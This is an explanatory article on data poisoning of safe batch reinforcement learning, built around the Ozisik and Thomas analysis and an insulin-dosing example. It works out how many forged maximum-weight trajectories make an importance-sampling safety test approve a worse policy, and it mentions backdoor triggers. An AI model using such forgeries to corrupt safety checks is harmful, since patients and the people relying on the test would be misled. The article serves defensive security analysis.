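# Data poisoning attacks on safe batch reinforcement learning

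## How safe batch reinforcement learning arrives at a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. In batch, or offline, reinforcement learning, the program cannot try anything out and must work out a better way of deciding from a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes. Safe batch reinforcement learning adds a final statistical test on the log. The new way of deciding replaces the old one only if the test shows, at a confidence level the user chose beforehand, that it is no worse. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the log to make the learning or the test go wrong.

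Researchers designed these methods for hospitals, insulin pumps and advertising systems, where trying out a bad policy harms patients or loses money. The log is often the only evidence about a new policy before it is used, so anyone who can write to the log can influence whether the policy is judged safe. The size of that influence depends on how the method calculates its result from the log.

### Insulin dosing as a decision problem

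People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and inject it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which does long-term damage. Too large a dose drives it low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma or death. Many patients use a bolus calculator, a formula that gives the dose for a meal:

dose = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (blood glucose − target glucose) / CF

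A physician tunes two numbers, CR and CF, to each patient. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software package, treats this tuning as a reinforcement learning problem. Each episode is one day, and the action is the choice of CR and CF that morning. A simulator then simulates the patient's meals and injections and measures glucose every three minutes. The reward for each measurement falls as glucose moves away from the target, with heavier penalties for low readings, and the day's reward is the average over all measurements.

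The general model behind this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the condition of the patient's body), a set of actions, a probability distribution for the first state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of each action a in each state s. Running a policy for an episode of τ steps leaves a trajectory, H = (S₀, A₀, R₀, …, S_τ₋₁, A_τ₋₁, R_τ₋₁), and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

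g(H) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ₋₁

Ozisik and Thomas knew of no earlier study of attacks on these methods when they wrote *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, which loses no generality as long as rewards are bounded and episodes end. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

In the batch setting, the data D consist of n trajectories from the policy in use, called the behaviour policy, πb. The proposed replacement is the evaluation policy, πe. In the diabetes tutorial, the behaviour policy draws CR at random between 5 and 15 and CF between 15 and 25 every morning, so the possible settings form a box. The new policies are smaller boxes inside it, each with a third of its area. The random draws matter because if the patient had used the same two numbers every day, the log would hold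 no information about any others.

### What the guarantee promises

Let a be an algorithm that takes a dataset D and returns a policy a(D). The guarantee is

Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J(πb) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the failure probability that the user will tolerate, typically 0.05 or 0.01. The probability refers to the draw of the data. If many hospitals each collected a log and ran the algorithm, then on average at most a fraction δ of them would end up with a worse policy than the one they had. It does not follow that 95% of the approved policies are good. An algorithm that approves a change in one run out of ten could be wrong in half of its approvals and still keep within δ = 0.05.

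The algorithm can always return πb, because J(πb) ≥ J(πb) holds for any data. It can therefore keep the guarantee even when the log is short or uninformative. An algorithm that only ever returned πb would also satisfy the guarantee but would be useless, so the aim is to find improvements often while still satisfying it. Many versions return "No Solution Found" instead of πb, which has the same practical effect because the policy stays unchanged. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page gives two reasons why this option is necessary: a user may define undesirable behaviour in a way that no solution can avoid, or may want very high confidence from very little data.

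*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on the value of a policy that has not yet been run. Their second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), used the bound to search for better policies. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to machine learning in general. The user supplies one or more measures of undesirable behaviour and sets the maximum probability that the algorithm will return a solution that violates one of them. The paper called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The formula above is the case in which the undesirable behaviour is a fall in expected return.

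For diabetes, the constraint was against increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar. Over 200 simulated trials, a conventional algorithm that only penalized low blood sugar in its reward often proposed settings that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. In the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial, with δ = 0.05, its algorithm began to return new settings at about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return some in every trial. It never broke the constraint in 100 trials at each data size, although δ would have permitted some failures.

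### From the log to a decision

The algorithm in the policy-improvement paper by Thomas and colleagues uses a fifth of the logged trajectories for candidate selection, which searches for a promising policy, and keeps the other four fifths for the safety test. This split avoids the multiple comparisons problem. If a test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies and accepting either if it passes can raise the probability of error to as much as 2δ, and a real search examines far more than two. Testing only one policy, on data held back from the search, keeps the probability of error at δ.

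Any batch learning algorithm could do the searching. Thomas and colleagues use one that predicts, from the small part of the data, what lower bound the test would produce for each policy. Among the policies that look likely to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none looks likely to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. With few trajectories this tends to overfit, so that a candidate looks excellent on one fifth of the log and fails on the rest. To counter this, they consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, with proportions set by cross-validation. In a half-and-half mixture, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 must have a new probability between 0.2 and 0.7. On mountain car, a standard test problem about driving an underpowered car out of a valley, this reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900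 trajectories to 400.

The guarantee does not depend on how well candidate selection works. A poor search produces poor candidates, and the safety test should reject them.

The safety test takes πe, the held-out trajectories (denoted D from here on) and J(πb). It computes a number L that lies below J(πe) with probability at least 1 − δ, and approves πe if L ≥ J(πb). If πe is worse than πb, approval requires L ≥ J(πb) > J(πe), which happens with probability at most δ. Only the construction of L remains to complete the proof.

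Ozisik and Thomas treat J(πb) as known for simplicity, but users can substitute a high-confidence upper bound on it. The tutorial gets its value for the old settings by simulating 5,000 days under them. A clinic could not do the same with a real patient, because it would take more than 13 years.

### Reweighting the returns

The held-out trajectories come from πb, but the test requires the value of πe. Importance sampling (IS) estimates this value by weighting each trajectory by the probability of its actions under πe divided by their probability under πb.

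w(H) = [πe(S₀, A₀) / πb(S₀, A₀)] × … × [πe(S_τ₋₁, A_τ₋₁) / πb(S_τ₋₁, A_τ₋₁)]

IS estimate of J(πe) = (1/n) × Σ w(Hᵢ) g(Hᵢ)

WIS estimate of J(πe) = Σ w(Hᵢ) g(Hᵢ) / Σ w(Hᵢ)

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. The transition probabilities cancel in both formulas because the body responds to a given dose in the same way under either policy. The analyst therefore doesn't need a model of the patient.

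A small invented example illustrates the two estimates. A patient eats two meals a day and takes a low or a high dose at each. Under πb, the dose is low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2; under πe, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Each low dose therefore multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each high dose multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| Day | Doses | Probability under πb | Probability under πe | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
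|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, low | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 2 | low, high | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.200 |
| 3 | low, low | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | high, low | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.600 |
| 5 | high, high | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.100 |

After four days, the weighted returns add up to 2.075 and the weights to 3.5, so IS gives 2.075/4 = 0.519 and WIS gives 2.075/3.5 = 0.593. The fifth day has two high doses and a good outcome. It raises IS to 10.175/5 = 2.035, although no return can exceed 1, and raises WIS to 10.175/12.5 = 0.814.

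Despite that absurd value, IS is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs πb might have produced is exactly J(πe). A day with two high doses is nine times as common under πe as under πb, so IS gives each such day in the log a weight of nine to compensate. As a result, a single rare day can dominate the estimate. Under πb, such a day occurs once in 25 days on average, but a forger could add one to the log at any time.

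WIS is steadier because it is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always stays between 0 and 1. But it is biased. If the log has only one trajectory, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that πb happened to get, whatever πe is. With more data, the average weight approaches 1 and the bias fades.

### The Hoeffding bound and the size of b

An estimate is not yet a bound. The tool for turning one into the other is a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The simplest one in use here is the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, lie between 0 and b, and share the mean μ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

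μ ≥ (1/n) × Σ Xᵢ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the safety test, Xᵢ is the weighted return w(Hᵢ) g(Hᵢ), μ is J(πe), and the right-hand side is L. Ozisik and Thomas's experiments used datasets of size n = 1,500. With that n and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. Dividing by 2n = 3,000 gives about 0.000999, whose square root is about 0.0316, so the test subtracts about 0.0316 × b from the average.

The margin grows in proportion to b, which is the largest possible importance weight, i*, because returns go up to 1. With the boxes of the diabetes tutorial, plain importance sampling would give each day a weight of 3 if its settings fall inside the new box and 0 otherwise, so b is 3 and the margin is 0.095. In the two-meal example, b is 9 and the margin is 0.284. If the current dosing in that example has a value of 0.55, the IS average has to reach 0.834 for a change to pass the test. Once b reaches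 about 32, the margin exceeds 1, the whole range of possible returns, and an unpoisoned log will hardly ever pass. Collecting more data helps slowly, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. For b = 100, getting it down to 0.05 takes about six million trajectories.

The value of b grows exponentially with the length of the episode. To find i*, Ozisik and Thomas search for the state and action with the largest ratio between the two policies and, if that ratio is above 1, raise it to the power of the number of steps. The evaluation paper of Thomas and colleagues shows the effect on a mountain-car problem of only 20 steps. There b was about 10^9.4, which takes a ratio of just under three at each step. The largest weighted return observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The Hoeffding lower bound at 95% confidence was −5,831,000, which is correct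 but uninformative because the quantity was already known to be at least 0.

They avoid this problem with a better inequality, which caps every weighted return at a threshold c before averaging. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on J(πe), and c replaces b in the bound. A low threshold lowers the mean too much and a high one makes the margin wide again, so they choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The inequality also uses the sample variance, which Hoeffding's inequality ignores. On the same 100,000 trajectories, with c near 100, the lower bound was 0.154. Using the sample variance without the cap gave −129,703.

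The policy-improvement paper also tried Student's t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. Both need fewer trajectories than the concentration inequality, but they rely on approximations that may fail, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". The 2019 paper uses the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions. In the 2015 experiments, the approximate methods' rate of wrongly approved policies stayed below 0.6% on mountain car and at zero on a gridworld and an advertising simulation, against a permitted 5%.

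WIS also avoids a large b. Because the estimate stays between 0 and 1, a user can set b = 1 and get a margin of only 0.0316 at n = 1,500, however different the two policies are. Hoeffding's inequality does not justify this, because it requires independent terms, and dividing every term by the same sum makes them dependent. It also bounds the expected value of the average, which for WIS is not quite J(πe). Ozisik and Thomas therefore analyse WIS under a separate, weaker definition of security, though they observe that safety tests are more likely to use WIS because it works better in practice and needs less data. The 2015 algorithm did not use WIS in the safety test, only to rank candidates, where a mistake can waste an opportunity to improve the policy but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

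### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

The design is still in use, mostly with better estimators. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) apply it to an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, such as a warehouse robot among machines running other firms' software. They split the log, learn a model of the partners and the surroundings from one part, and evaluate candidate policies on the other. Their "doubly robust" estimator combines importance weights with the model's predictions, which lowers the variance, and it stays unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the behaviour policies are known. They test every candidate rather than one, which requires dividing δ by the number of candidates. If none passes, the algorithm returns no solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence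 Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same division into candidate selection and safety test to language models.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, instead of fixing the new policy and testing it. The method uses data from the safe policy to find how far the ratio between new and old action probabilities may rise, then enforces that limit while the new policy runs. It controls the expected loss, so its guarantee differs from a Seldonian one, but the evidence is still a reweighted log from the safe policy.

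Refusing to certify can mean rejecting a safe policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) offers guarantees for safe offline learning without assumptions about the data's distribution. In its experiments, the procedure declined to certify one draw of data on a task called PointGoal2, although the policy learned from that draw would have been safe, with a cost of 21.0 against a budget of 25.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

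The bound holds only if the trajectories are independent of one another. The tutorial's simulator ensures this by starting each day afresh. In a real patient, the effects of a bad evening can last into the next morning, so trajectories from consecutive days may not be independent.

The trajectories must also come from πb, and the analyst must know πb's probabilities because they are the denominators of the weights. Software that draws its settings at random can store those probabilities. A physician who adjusts doses by judgement leaves no such record, so someone has to estimate them. The lower bound still holds if πe might take actions that πb never would, because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, IS then underestimates the value of πe.

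The guarantees assume that the future resembles the past, and Thomas and colleagues say they are only approximate where it does not. The risk of accepting a bad policy also accumulates over repeated runs. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the original paper on this point. The chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most δ times the number of runs, which is 0.5 for ten runs at δ = 0.05.

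Finally, the log has to record what happened. Ozisik and Thomas cite work on treating sepsis in intensive care whose training data came from doctors' handwritten notes, where missing and badly written entries are hard to parse automatically. Even careful processing can change a record. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) use a gridworld and the diabetes simulator that the tutorial's software approximates to examine the common practice of aggregating patient data into fixed time intervals. Glucose readings taken every three minutes will show a short spell of hypoglycaemia that an hourly average can hide.

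## What an attacker can change, and why the confidence level does not cover it

The failure probability δ accounts only for the chance that a log sampled from πb is unrepresentative. Forged records do not come from πb, so they break the assumptions behind the Hoeffding bound.

In the two-meal example, a day with two high doses has a probability of 0.04 under πb, so a log of 1,500 days contains about 60 such days on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.6. A count of 109 would be more than six standard deviations above that average. This practically never happens by chance, but an attacker can produce it by adding 49 rows to the log. The safety test does not count such days, although an analyst who knows πb could.

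Prinster and colleagues list extensions of Seldonian algorithms to populations that change after training and to environments that drift over time. These extensions deal with accurate records of real changes, so they don't cover forged data.

### Why lowering δ helps so little

A forged trajectory does the most damage if it has the largest possible weight, i*, and the largest possible return, 1. Adding k of these to n honest trajectories contributes k × i* / (n + k) to the average. The Hoeffding margin on the enlarged log is i* √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) ). Since i* appears in both, it drops out, and the forged trajectories cancel the margin once

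k ≥ √( (n + k) ln(1/δ) / 2 )

If i* is very large, this is about all it takes to get a bad policy approved, because i* multiplies any excess. If i* is small, the attacker needs some more forged trajectories to make up the real difference in value between the two policies. The smallest k that satisfies the inequality is:

| δ | k for 1,500 honest trajectories | Share of the log | k for 150,000 honest trajectories | Share of the log |
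|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 3.2% | 475 | 0.32% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 3.8% | 589 | 0.39% |
| 0.001 | 74 | 4.7% | 722 | 0.48% |

In Ozisik and Thomas's experiments, bad policies began to pass the importance-sampling test at 49, the same number as in the first row.

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of trajectories the attacker must forge from 49 to 74. The change affects honest users more, because they need 2.3 times as much data to get the same margin. Doubling the attacker's original 49 forgeries to 98 would require a δ of about 1 in 160,000. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. If the log is a hundred times longer, the attacker has to forge only about ten times as many trajectories, so the share of the log that must be false falls to a tenth.

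### What the attacker alters, and how much

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which the attacker can influence the data but not the learning algorithm. It describes this attacker as more realistic than one who edits the parameters of a trained model. Researchers have studied attackers with quite different powers within that limit.

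Ozisik and Thomas let the attacker add k made-up trajectories to the held-out data. An attacker who replaces k existing trajectories faces nearly the same problem, because they must still choose the new trajectories after deciding which ones to delete. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead let the attacker rewrite a fixed fraction of the transitions in any way. A transition is one step of an episode and consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They also consider an attacker who can change only the rewards.

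*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) limits both the fraction of transitions the attacker can alter and the size of each change. The limit on size is meant to keep the altered records from standing out as anomalies. In the experiments, the attacker only shifts recorded states, which in a clinic would mean changing measurements slightly, without inventing patients. Datasets without rewards are also vulnerable, as *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) shows by poisoning demonstrations.

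Other attackers need access to the running system. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews work in which the attacker changes an agent's action before it takes effect or changes how the environment responds.

The effect of a limit such as 5% on the data an attacker can corrupt depends heavily on whether it counts trajectories or transitions. Corrupting 5% of the trajectories leaves the other 95% untouched, but if episodes have 20 steps, an attacker who can corrupt 5% of the transitions can change one step in every trajectory. Because importance sampling multiplies the ratios of all the steps, one altered state or action can change the weight of a whole trajectory.

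### What the attacker knows and wants

Ozisik and Thomas assume the attacker knows everything the safety test uses: the behaviour policy πb, its value J(πb), the evaluation policy πe, the concentration inequality, the method of computing the weights, the confidence level and the dataset. The lower bound rises with the weight and the return of a forged trajectory whatever the rest of the log contains, so the attacker needs only πb and πe to design the forgery. The other items help the attacker work out how many copies to add.

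πe is the harder of the two to find out, because it does not exist until candidate selection has finished. An attacker who tampers with records during collection has to guess what the search will propose, unless they can also access the stored data between the two stages. Lobo and colleagues also assume a fully informed attacker, and they argue that this is common in healthcare, where developers often publish their models so that others can check them before use. *CS-GBA* (2026) assumes a less informed attacker, who can read and edit the dataset but otherwise treats the learner as a black box.

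An attacker's most direct aim is to get a bad policy approved, but they may also want to block a good one by adding trajectories that lower its estimated value. Ozisik and Thomas do not consider this second case because it does not cause a worse policy to be approved. The guarantee still holds, but patients stay on worse doses than they could have had, and "No Solution Found" is a common enough result that it may not arouse suspicion. The method of Lobo and colleagues can serve either aim, since changing the sign of the attacker's objective turns an overestimate into an underestimate.

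Attacks on the learning stage can have more specific goals. According to Lobo and colleagues, most earlier work tried to make the agent learn a policy chosen by the attacker or to steer it into a chosen state. A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger, a pattern in the state that makes the policy take an action the attacker chose. In *CS-GBA*, the attacker changes at most about 5% of the transitions, and the resulting policy should perform about as well as a clean one until the trigger appears. If the trigger is rare, a test of average return is unlikely to reject the policy because of the backdoor.

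A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper found it odd that they did not study attacks on how πe is chosen. Ozisik and Thomas answer in the paper that corrupting the candidate-selection data can make bad candidates more frequent, but the safety violation comes mainly from the test. This is right as long as the held-out data are clean. In practice, the candidate-selection and held-out data usually come from the same log, so an attacker who can write to one can probably write to the other.

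### Corruption during collection and afterwards

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate attacks by when they happen. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes while the behaviour policy is running. The attacker can see everything so far and alter any number of steps. Each alteration may affect later steps, so Liu and colleagues count the trajectories changed. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the data after collection. An edit to one transition then doesn't affect the others, so they count transitions. Both counts include additions and deletions as well as alterations.

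Suppose a glucose meter gives a false high reading before breakfast. The bolus calculator recommends too much insulin, the patient's glucose drops, and the patient eats something to correct it. The later entries may be accurate, but they describe a day that would have gone differently without the false reading. If someone instead edits the breakfast reading in the database a month later, the other entries stay the same, and the recorded dose no longer matches the reading.

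Editing a recorded state after the decision can therefore leave an inconsistency that someone could find. It can also corrupt the importance weight without changing the action. If an analyst uses the edited state to recompute πb's probability of choosing the dose, the result is not the probability with which πb actually chose it. Storing the probability at the time of the decision avoids this, provided the attacker cannot edit the stored value too.

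### How false records could get in

Clinical notes and devices are both sources of errors. Ozisik and Thomas do not want to assume that the mistakes in clinical notes are minor, such as a wrong height, and mention records with the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name. For devices, they cite laboratory experiments in which Petit and colleagues attacked the cameras and sensors of self-driving cars. They also compare 49 corrupt trajectories with a morning's data from a wrongly set insulin pump, but this comparison depends on what counts as an episode. If an episode is a day, as in the diabetes tutorial, one faulty pump would take seven weeks to produce 49 trajectories, while 49 pumps with a bad software update would produce them in a day.

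Liu and colleagues point to datasets from outside sources, collected by policies unknown to the learner. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, includes public datasets, insiders and crowdsourced labelling in its memorandum on data poisoning. Public datasets are probably a smaller problem for a Seldonian safety test than for other offline learners, because the test needs a log from a known πb, and that log usually comes from the user's own system. But Lobo and colleagues note that when analysts have to estimate πb from the log, an attacker can distort the estimate and therefore the weights.

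An insider with permission to edit the log is perhaps the most plausible attacker. Ozisik and Thomas cite the data breaches at Equifax, Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee to show that attacks on databases are a real concern. Those breaches are known mainly as thefts of data, however, and poisoning requires the ability to change it.

There is no known case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed batch reinforcement learner, and the known incidents involve other kinds of system. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?* recounts how users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, manipulated its learning within 24 hours. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a coordinated attempt by the pro-Russian Pravda network to make language models repeat its propaganda. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want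 to corrupt the data models learn from* reports on a movement that publishes corrupted material for future models to learn from. The article also suggests that systems in hospitals and banks may be more attractive targets, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A successful attack on a safety test would look like an ordinary approval, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

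### Does protection against the worst case cover accidents?

Most errors in real data are not deliberate, so the case for studying attackers rests partly on Ozisik and Thomas's claim that an algorithm that withstands adversarial attacks will also withstand ordinary anomalies. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody knows how much worse the worst case is than realistic faults, which makes it hard to tell whether the defence is worth the effort.

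In the two-meal example, suppose that 49 of the 1,549 days are corrupt. If an attacker forges them all with two high doses and a return of 1, they contribute 49 × 9 / 1,549 = 0.285 to the IS average, enough to cancel the margin. If a fault records a return of 1 on 49 ordinary days, they contribute only about 0.03, because the average weight under πb is 1. In general, the worst case exceeds this kind of error by a factor of i*, which can be very large in long episodes. But if a faulty pump logs every dose as high, each of the 49 days gets the full weight of 9. With real returns averaging 0.5, they contribute 0.14, half the worst case. Errors in recorded actions can therefore be far more dangerous than errors in recorded outcomes.

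Experiments also show that optimised changes do more damage than random ones, though how much more varies. Lobo and colleagues found that random changes to the same number of records as an optimised attack, within the same size limit, caused no significant error in the estimated value of a policy. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL, a common offline learner, to control a simulated walking robot. It scored 3,718 with clean data, 3,152 with random noise and 681 with optimised changes.

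*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller difference between random and adversarial corruption, with 30% of the transitions corrupted. CQL lost 42% of its performance on average under random corruption and 67% under adversarial corruption. IQL, another common learner, lost 31% and 46%. These averages include corrupted rewards, for which the two conditions are not directly comparable, because the random version drew rewards from between −30 and 30 while the adversarial version only reversed their sign.

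In some of Yang and colleagues' tests, random noise did more harm than the attack. When they corrupted the recorded states of the same walking robot, their robust version of IQL scored 28.4 with random noise and 70.0 with adversarial changes. They had computed the adversarial changes against a different, previously trained agent, so the attack was evidently not the worst possible for this learner. A learner that survives a particular attack may therefore still fail under noise. Ozisik and Thomas aim for a guarantee that holds for every change within the stated limit, and their claim needs a proof of that.

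Even then, the guarantee covers only accidents that stay within its limit. A guarantee against 50 corrupt trajectories covers 50 misread notes, however badly the software misread them. It does not cover a glucose meter that reads slightly low all year, or the hourly averaging that Frost and colleagues examined, because these affect every record.

The user also has to choose the limit, and a third reviewer doubted that a realistic one is always available. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the known error rates of data-processing software. That is a reasonable way to estimate how many notes a program will misread, but not how many records an attacker will add.

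## Forged trajectories that make an unsafe policy pass the safety test

Ozisik and Thomas work out which k forged trajectories an attacker should add, for a given k, and how much these trajectories can raise the lower bound L. They also ran the attack on two simulated problems, each with 1,500 genuine trajectories. In both problems, adding 49 forged trajectories got a worse policy approved when the test used importance sampling, and adding one did so when it used weighted importance sampling.

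The largest possible importance weight, i*, and the width of the margin the test subtracts affect these counts more than the two problems do.

### The most damaging trajectory

Let h(N) = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ), which is the Hoeffding margin for N trajectories when b = 1. At N = 1,500 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.0316. Suppose the attacker adds k copies of a trajectory with weight w and return g to n honest trajectories whose weights add up to β. The lower bounds become

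IS: L = ( Σ wᵢgᵢ + k w g ) / (n + k) − i* h(n + k)

WIS: L = ( Σ wᵢgᵢ + k w g ) / (β + k w) − h(n + k)

For IS, the choice of trajectory affects only the product w g, so the attacker wants both factors as large as possible. For WIS, the weight also appears in the denominator. A small increase in w changes the WIS estimate in proportion to Σ wᵢ(g − gᵢ), which is positive only if the forged return is above the weighted average of the honest ones. Adding weight to a trajectory with a low return can therefore lower the estimate. With g = 1, the sum can't be negative, so more weight never lowers the estimate. The best attack on either estimator is therefore to add k copies of a trajectory with weight i* and return 1. Mixing in other trajectories gains nothing, because none would raise the estimate more than another copy of this one.

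If two policies differ in some state, at least one action there has a probability ratio above 1, because the action probabilities add up to 1 under both policies. i* is the largest such ratio raised to the power of the episode length, so even a small difference makes i* grow exponentially with the number of steps. A ratio of 1.1 gives an i* of 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100. A ratio of 2 gives 1,024 after 10 steps and about 10^30 after 100.

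A ratio of 2 can arise from ordinary policies, such as when πb chooses between two actions with equal probability and πe always takes the same one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a similar case to show a weakness of importance sampling (IS). A moderately large log from a uniformly random policy should contain enough information to evaluate any other policy, yet the variance of the IS estimate for a deterministic policy still grows exponentially with episode length.

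### Could an analyst spot the forgery?

The worst-case trajectory has the same state and action at every step, which many real systems could never produce. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked whether the forged trajectory has to be possible, and suggested that a model of the environment might identify records that don't fit the others. Ozisik and Thomas replied that the analyst does not know the transition and reward functions, and that rare but genuine events may look just as odd. They acknowledged that knowledge of a particular field might expose some impossible trajectories.

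This answer is convincing for a patient's metabolism but less so for a problem with known rules. One of the two test problems is a 3×3 grid in which the only reward is for reaching a particular corner. An agent that stays in any other cell never gets the reward, so a trajectory that has it staying there with a return of 1 is plainly false.

Such checks would force the attacker to forge more trajectories but wouldn't stop the attack. If i* is very large, a forger who uses trajectories with half the return or half the weight needs 98 of them instead of 49. At a tenth of the weight, the forger needs 555. But an analyst who can rule out impossible trajectories would probably also stop counting them towards i*, because this narrows the margin and lets more good policies pass. The maximum weight would then belong to a possible trajectory, and about 49 copies of it would be enough.

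The diabetes problem has only one decision per episode, so a forged episode doesn't need an impossible sequence of states. The policies draw CR and CF from triangular distributions, whose density rises in a straight line from zero at one end of the range to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the other end. Suppose the peak for CR, on a range from 5 to 50, moves from 27.5 under πb to 7.25 under πe. The density under πe is then 10 times the density under πb at every value between 5 and 7.25. If a similar shift for CF also gives a ratio of 10, the weight of the day is 100. The settings on a forged day would lie within the permitted range, but its return of 1 is more likely to attract attention, because real days in this simulator averaged about 0.2.

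### α-security

Ozisik and Thomas measure vulnerability by how much higher the pass mark would have to be for the guarantee to survive the attack. Write φ(πe, D, J) for the result of the safety test on the log D when the pass mark is J, and m(D, k) for the log after an attack strategy m has added k trajectories. Suppose that πe is worse than πb and that πe never takes an action that πb would not. The test is α-secure for these policies, this k and logs of size n if, for every strategy m,

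Pr( φ(πe, m(D, k), J(πb) + α) = True ) < δ

With α = 0, the ordinary test would keep its guarantee despite the attack. With α = 0.3, the guarantee holds only if the test requires L ≥ J(πb) + 0.3. Every test is secure with an infinite α, since it then approves nothing, so the useful number is the smallest α that preserves the guarantee.

The definition applies only to tests that are safe on clean data. WIS with Hoeffding's inequality is not provably safe, so Ozisik and Thomas use a weaker condition for it. With L(D) for the lower bound computed from the log D, a test is quasi-α-secure if every attack strategy m satisfies

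Pr( L(m(D, k)) ≥ J(πb) + α ) ≤ Pr( L(D) ≥ J(πb) )

Under quasi-α-security, the test with the higher pass mark approves the bad policy on poisoned data no more often than the ordinary test does on clean data. If the ordinary test approves the policy on 20% of clean logs, the test with the higher pass mark may approve it equally often on poisoned ones. Quasi-α-security therefore measures only the harm that the attack adds.

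Ozisik's *Research Statement* treats security against false records as a requirement separate from safety. Her dissertation, *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild* (2021), concludes that the attacks show how important it is to collect data randomly. This is true of corruption during collection, but random collection does not protect against someone who edits the stored log later.

### How far k forgeries can move the bound

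To prove that a test is secure, it is enough to find α, the largest rise in L that any attack can cause on any log. If the poisoned bound is above J(πb) + α, the clean bound must be above J(πb). With the threshold raised to J(πb) + α, the test therefore approves an unsafe πe on a poisoned log only if the ordinary test would have approved it on the clean log. If the ordinary test is safe, that approval has probability less than δ.

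Subtracting the clean IS bound from the poisoned one gives

rise in IS bound = i* [ h(n) − h(n + k) ] + [ k / (n + k) ] × ( i* − honest IS average )

The first part exists because a longer log has a narrower margin, even if the extra trajectories are false. The second part, usually much the larger, is the pull of the forgeries on the average. The rise is greatest if the honest average is zero, which happens when every honest trajectory has a return of zero:

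α′(IS) = i* [ h(n) − h(n + k) + k / (n + k) ]

The same subtraction for WIS gives

rise in WIS bound = h(n) − h(n + k) + [ k i* / (β + k i*) ] × ( 1 − honest WIS average )

This is greatest if the honest returns are all zero and the honest weights add up to as little as possible. The worst-case log that Ozisik and Thomas use has n − 1 trajectories of weight zero and one with the smallest possible weight, i_min:

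α′(WIS) = h(n) − h(n + k) + k i* / (i_min + k i*)

The prime marks these values as upper limits. The smallest valid α depends on which logs πb can produce, and therefore on an environment nobody knows exactly. Ozisik and Thomas instead take the worst case over all logs that any policy could produce, and say the result may be slightly loose.

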